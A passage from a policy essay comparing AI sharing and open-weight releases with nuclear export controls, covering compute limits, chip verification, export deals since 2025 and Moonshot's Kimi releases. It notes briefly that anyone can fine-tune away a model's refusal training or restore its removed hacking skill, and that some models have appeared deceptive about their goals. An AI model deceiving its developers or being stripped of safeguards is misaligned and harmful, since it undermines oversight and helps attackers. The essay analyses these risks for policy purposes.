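| Hosted access | Leased reactor fuel | Everything, immediately | Requests and answers |
| Chips | A reactor | Future deliveries and support | Little without inspection or controls built into the chip |
| Model weights | Published reprocessing chemistry | Nothing once copied | Nothing |
| Training of people | Training of nuclear scientists | Nothing already learned | Nothing |

Hosted access gives a supplier even more control than leased fuel did, because the supplier can cut off access at once, whereas a reactor can run for years on the fuel it already has. Chips, like a reactor that needs no refuelling, keep working after deliveries stop, although they gradually fall behind newer ones.

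Recipients may dislike hosted access because suppliers can cut it off, which is partly why suppliers like it. A hospital system or tax office that depends on a foreign model could stop working during a diplomatic dispute. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that strengthen recipients but remain safe if a recipient leaves the agreement, and considers designing them crucial to the plan. No single item in the table does both. A supplier could combine hosted access to its best models with training and older chips, so that a cutoff would hurt a recipient without crippling its public services.

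### Separating useful AI from dangerous AI

Engineers could separate civilian value from military potential in some nuclear technology, such as Iran's redesigned Arak reactor, but not in peaceful nuclear explosives.

Peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate for general-purpose AI. Hatz observes in a co-written series on Atoms for Peace that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an attacker exploit them. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that frontier models now pose real risks to cybersecurity.

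*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering specialized models for fields such as healthcare, or general models one to three generations behind the best. Sharing older models is a more promising compromise than sharing older nuclear weapons would be. As AI Frontiers points out, even a primitive bomb transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. But an older model is safe to share only if it was not dangerous when new.

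Scher and colleagues would set limits on AI by the amount of computation used in training. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

Inspectors can check a computing limit as they can an enrichment level, but a fixed computing limit permits more capable models as algorithms improve, whereas uranium enriched to 20% is no closer to weapons grade than it was in 1955. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit would after four years perform as well as one that had originally needed 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the coalition change the limits, and would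 also restrict research on better algorithms.

### Checking compliance

In both Iraq and Iran, IAEA inspectors were better at accounting for declared material than at finding secret work.

Most plans for checking compliance with AI agreements rely on counting chips, because software is too easy to copy and hide. In one study Hatz reviewed, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. In another, Girish Sastry and colleagues support controlling computing power but note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing trained weights creates a risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

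Scher and colleagues show how intrusive such a system might be. They would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would search for hidden ones. O'Keefe is less certain that countries can verify an agreement at a cost they would accept.

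Under hosted access, a supplier can see from its logs what a country does with the shared model, but not whether the country has a secret laboratory that uses other chips. Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty in Iraq.

### Whether suppliers would enforce the terms

Suppliers have often found reasons not to punish nuclear customers, as Carter did when he sent fuel to Tarapur. The United States was firmer with Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on it for defence. An international agency would not remove the reluctance to punish. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA can only report a violation, leaving sanctions or military action to the UN Security Council and individual governments.

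AI suppliers would have similar reasons to hesitate before cutting off a large customer. Their companies would lose sales, and the customer might be an ally or a source of investment. O'Keefe adds that governments may be lenient towards their own leading companies, especially if they want the technology for national security.

Recipients also need to trust the supplier, and the new condition on India's fuel showed that a supplier can change the terms. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes phased, reversible steps and penalties agreed in advance, but says these probably wouldn't work if advanced AI made one country powerful enough to break its promises with little consequence. To persuade China to stop its most advanced AI work, the United States might have to share power, for example by giving China a say in how American systems are used.

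According to Hatz's review, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues draw a related lesson from the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that makes one country's lead permanent. They think the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in stopping further proliferation. If they are right, smaller countries might join an American-led coalition for its benefits, but China would need a different reason to join.

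### If-then commitments

Hatz's co-written series suggests concentrating on dangerous capabilities instead of restricting hardware, which could deepen the division between rival blocs. Its main example is the if-then commitment, in which a developer or government decides in advance to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain capability. For instance, a company might promise not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it had effective safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for risks without slowing development unnecessarily.

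Under this arrangement, countries could keep developing AI until a test showed that a model had reached an agreed trigger for stopping. Nobody would need a monopoly on chips, and rivals could accept the same rule. But they would still need reliable tests and a way to make one another stop.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises the objection that people may ignore their own triggers. If developers had written commitments in 2020, they might have promised to pause when a model appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. Nobody made those promises, so this thought experiment cannot show that developers would break real ones. The Tarapur dispute is better evidence of the danger, because the 1978 Act worked like an if-then commitment and the president set it aside.

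### What governments have offered since 2025

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which came close to trading chips for restraint. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained cut off. A large middle group faced limits, but a government in this group could double its national limit, to about 100,000 advanced chips, by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy.

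Turkel reports in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that critics, including the American chip industry's trade association, considered the system unrealistic and unenforceable. The middle group even included NATO members such as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

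Trump chose to promote exports instead. In July 2025 he ordered a programme to sell complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Sellers must follow export controls, but the order does not require the buyers' governments to regulate AI or open their own projects to inspection. In his 2026 essay, Amodei argues against trying to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" and asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

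The largest deals have been in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the Commerce Department allowed the companies G42, in the Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent, subject to security and reporting requirements. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, had recommended safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the American lead in computing power. Such conditions can help stop chips from reaching China, but they do not require the Gulf states to limit the AI they build.

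In December 2025 Trump also said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, the United States' main rival, if the United States received 25% of the revenue. These sales would not require China to promise restraint.

China has also made offers. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and a year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. O'Keefe expected Chips for Peace to face competition from Chinese aid with fewer conditions. Countries that dislike American terms may therefore be able to bargain as Brazil did in the 1970s.

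In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues had suggested as a possible forum for negotiating benefit-sharing. The UN has no large stock of chips or frontier models to distribute, so, like the early IAEA, it would depend on what the leading countries chose to supply.

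## Openly released AI models and the nuclear precedent

Some AI developers already share their models publicly and ask for no restraint in return. In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has about 3 trillion weights, the parameters learned in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and alter it.

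Developers often call such models open source. In AI this mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. A company can publish the weights and still keep its training data and methods secret. When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, it also published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

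### What publishing a model resembles

Reactor exports are a poor analogy for openly released AI models. The supplier of a reactor knew the buyer, set conditions before delivery and could often inspect the reactor afterwards. Most buyers also needed fuel or spare parts for years. A developer that publishes a model's weights does not know who has copied them, and those who have need nothing more from the developer. It can attach a licence, but it has no practical way to enforce one against a criminal or a foreign army. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that governments can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and scientists crossing a border. They have nothing comparable to look for when someone copies a file.

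Training foreign scientists is a closer parallel in one respect, because a supplier cannot take back a scientist's skills or a copied model. But training was slow and selective. About a thousand foreigners had taken the American government's formal nuclear courses by mid-1959, and they needed years and a well-equipped institute to put their knowledge to military use. AI Frontiers compares AI's possible contribution to weapons of mass destruction with that of extra physics PhDs, which nobody regulates like weapons. The comparison leaves out speed and numbers. Thousands of people can copy a model in a day, whereas a university takes years to train one physicist, who may refuse to work on a bomb or leave the country, as many of Yugoslavia's scientists did.

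Publishing a model's weights is most like declassification. At Geneva in 1955, French and American scientists described how to extract plutonium from used fuel. They could not withdraw the information, and it was available to governments that had made no commitments. India used the American chemistry at its Trombay plant, and Iranian chemists used it to separate plutonium in secret.

The two cases differ in how much work the recipient still has to do. India did not separate plutonium until 1964, nine years after Geneva. It first had to buy engineering designs, build a shielded plant and run a reactor to produce the used fuel. A downloaded model already works, so it is closer to the finished plant than to the chemistry papers. Moonshot's technical report is more like those papers, because readers would need data, chips and engineers to use it.

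| | Reactor export | Published reprocessing chemistry | Training of specialists | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | A chosen buyer | Anyone | Chosen students | Anyone |
| Supplier's later control | Inspection, fuel and parts | None | Little | None |
| What a user still needs | Fuel, and a plant to extract plutonium | A plant and used fuel | An institute, equipment and material | Computers |
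| Time before it is useful | Years | Years | Years | Hours or days |

The largest models need expensive computers. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes in a common compressed format that uses four bits per parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 19 of them, which would have cost about $600,000 in 2025. The reprocessing plant that Pakistan ordered from France in the 1970s had a reported price of $150 million, and Pakistan would still have needed used reactor fuel for it. People can also rent chips by the hour or choose a smaller model.

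Nineteen chips is only slightly more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. A rule strict enough to prevent secret training would therefore do little to stop people from running models that others had already published.

### The case for open release

Open release spreads benefits quickly. Other companies can host a published model and compete on price, and local developers can adapt it to their own language or industry. Xinhua reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that worldwide downloads of Chinese open-weight language models have passed 10 billion. One developer can download a model many times, so these figures overstate the number of users, but they suggest large demand.

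Published weights also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model will not lose it in a diplomatic dispute, the way it could lose access to a hosted one. Running the model still requires chips, however, and a hospital in a poor country is more likely to rent a large model from a hosting company. Even then, it can change hosts and keep the same model.

Another argument for releasing a model's weights is that researchers can then study how it works internally and test it without asking the developer. But some testing can be done without publishing the weights. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes released their findings on Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before Moonshot published the model's weights.

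A company that openly releases an AI model may gain influence, as may its country. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it was short of computing capacity. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that giving away the weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own computers. By March 2026, users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

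This is a weaker kind of influence than the United States had over Taiwan, whose power stations needed American fuel. China cannot threaten to take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it can hope that they will build products around Chinese models and pay for related services later.

### The case against

The main objection to releasing a model openly is that the developer cannot take it back. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can release a safer version, but the old copies remain.

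Anyone with a model's weights can also undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their own, and Klyman and Piliero describe it as easy and inexpensive. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for copies on other people's computers.

Moonshot tried a more lasting safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would learn less about how to carry them out. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement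 over that model.

The method resembles denaturing, the 1946 proposal for making fissile material unsuitable for bombs. A country could have reversed denaturing in an estimated one to three years. Similarly, someone could try to restore the missing hacking skill by fine-tuning the model on the kind of material Moonshot had left out. That would take some expertise, data and computing, but no specialized facility.

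Models improve so quickly that it is hard to judge a release by the previous one. In July the British and American institutes' assessment was fairly reassuring. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot used a different test in October, so the scores are not directly comparable, but Kimi K3 again got about a third, and its successor got 81%.

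Evidence of misuse has also emerged. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses, often relying on what the NCSC called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models. One attack program, Artex, was reportedly used against the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

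*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports important caveats from the NCSC. None of the weaknesses was new. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily.

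The report is therefore good evidence that open models make attacks easier, but not that they make new kinds of attack possible. It also does not show how much open release contributed, because the agency named illegal resale alongside open models without saying how many attacks involved each. Some of the attackers might have been able to use hosted models instead.

States could benefit too. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) expect that openly releasing highly capable general-purpose models could affect how countries compete in military AI. An army that cannot train a frontier model can download one and adapt it without depending on a supplier that might object.

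### Competition between Chinese and American developers

Chinese companies release the strongest open models. In September 2026 the leading one was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the electronics and car maker Xiaomi. By late October Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). American companies still have the best models overall, but they keep them closed and sell access. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. By another measure, it matched an American closed model within 93 days.

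In the 1970s, some reactor suppliers offered more sensitive technology because they expected a rival to win the order otherwise. Some recent AI history fits this pattern. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that several Western companies released open models within about a week in the autumn. One was Beam, from the New York company Reflection AI, which presents it as an advance for Western open models. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Beam scored about as well as a Chinese model from July that already had a successor.

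Moonshot's safety decision also depended on its rivals. The company wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open model, had scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so Moonshot could publish a model that scored 81% without raising the limit. This rule is sensible for one company, but if every company follows it, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them.

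Open release makes this problem worse than it was with reactors. A reactor sold on weak terms went to one buyer, and other suppliers could still insist on strict terms elsewhere, whereas an open model is available to everyone. Suppose five developers can each build a model with some dangerous skill, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping it private. The chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of at least one release. With ten developers, the chance of a release rises to 89%.

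However, competition has not pushed everyone towards openness. The leading American companies have kept their best models closed despite the Chinese releases, because they earn money by selling access. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving its model away. Similarly, in the reactor market, West Germany was a challenger, and it offered Brazil the enrichment technology the United States had refused to sell.

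American export controls may have slowed Chinese developers but also made them more willing to release their models openly. A company that cannot get enough chips to serve its customers has more reason to let others run its model. Moonshot was short of computing capacity, and in July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

AI Frontiers argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear fission in world politics is the bomb. Most uses of AI are commercial, and a rule that treated every model like fissile material would be absurd. But AI's generality also makes sharing harder to control, because a supplier cannot remove the harmful uses and leave the rest.

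Klyman and Piliero draw a similar contrast, writing that there are "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear technology, and that enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. But France, Britain and Japan reprocessed fuel for power stations, many civilian research reactors ran on weapon-grade uranium, and the same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material. Nuclear technology and AI are more alike here than the objection suggests, though a nuclear supplier could at least choose to provide a less dangerous reactor.

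The objection about excludability is stronger. AI Frontiers calls the non-proliferation system "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no cartel can withhold them. The nuclear cartel's controls were also imperfect, but they still delayed proliferation in South Korea and Taiwan. AI suppliers can achieve a similar delay only by acting before release or by limiting access to the chips that people need to run large models.

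AI's value rises gradually, unlike the bomb's, as AI Frontiers notes. That is a good reason to fear a single model release less than a single new nuclear state, but it also leaves developers with no natural stopping point. IAEA inspectors can work with a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, while Moonshot had to choose its own limit on hacking skill.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a further objection from two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs*, who argue that nothing in the history of nuclear weapons corresponds to giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. This is true of the weapons themselves, since no government has ever offered bombs to the public, but it is less true of nuclear technology as a whole. Anyone with a plant could use the reprocessing chemistry released at Geneva, and Indian engineers adapted it to local conditions. The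 experts are right that governments released knowledge in 1955, and that each country had to turn it into a capability for itself.

The critics propose other precedents. AI Frontiers prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and Klyman and Piliero suggest agreements on how states behave, like the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal intellectual property through hacking. Standards could help by requiring developers to test models before publishing them. Both approaches help less after release, because an anonymous user who has altered a model has no licence that can be revoked, and criminals are not parties to agreements between states.

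Gibbons also criticizes the nuclear comparison but finds one use for it, as a warning against giving individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies decide which AI models to release. Declassification in the 1950s was more orderly. A government agency reviewed the technical reports and released only some of them in full, whereas Moonshot decided for itself how much hacking ability to make public.
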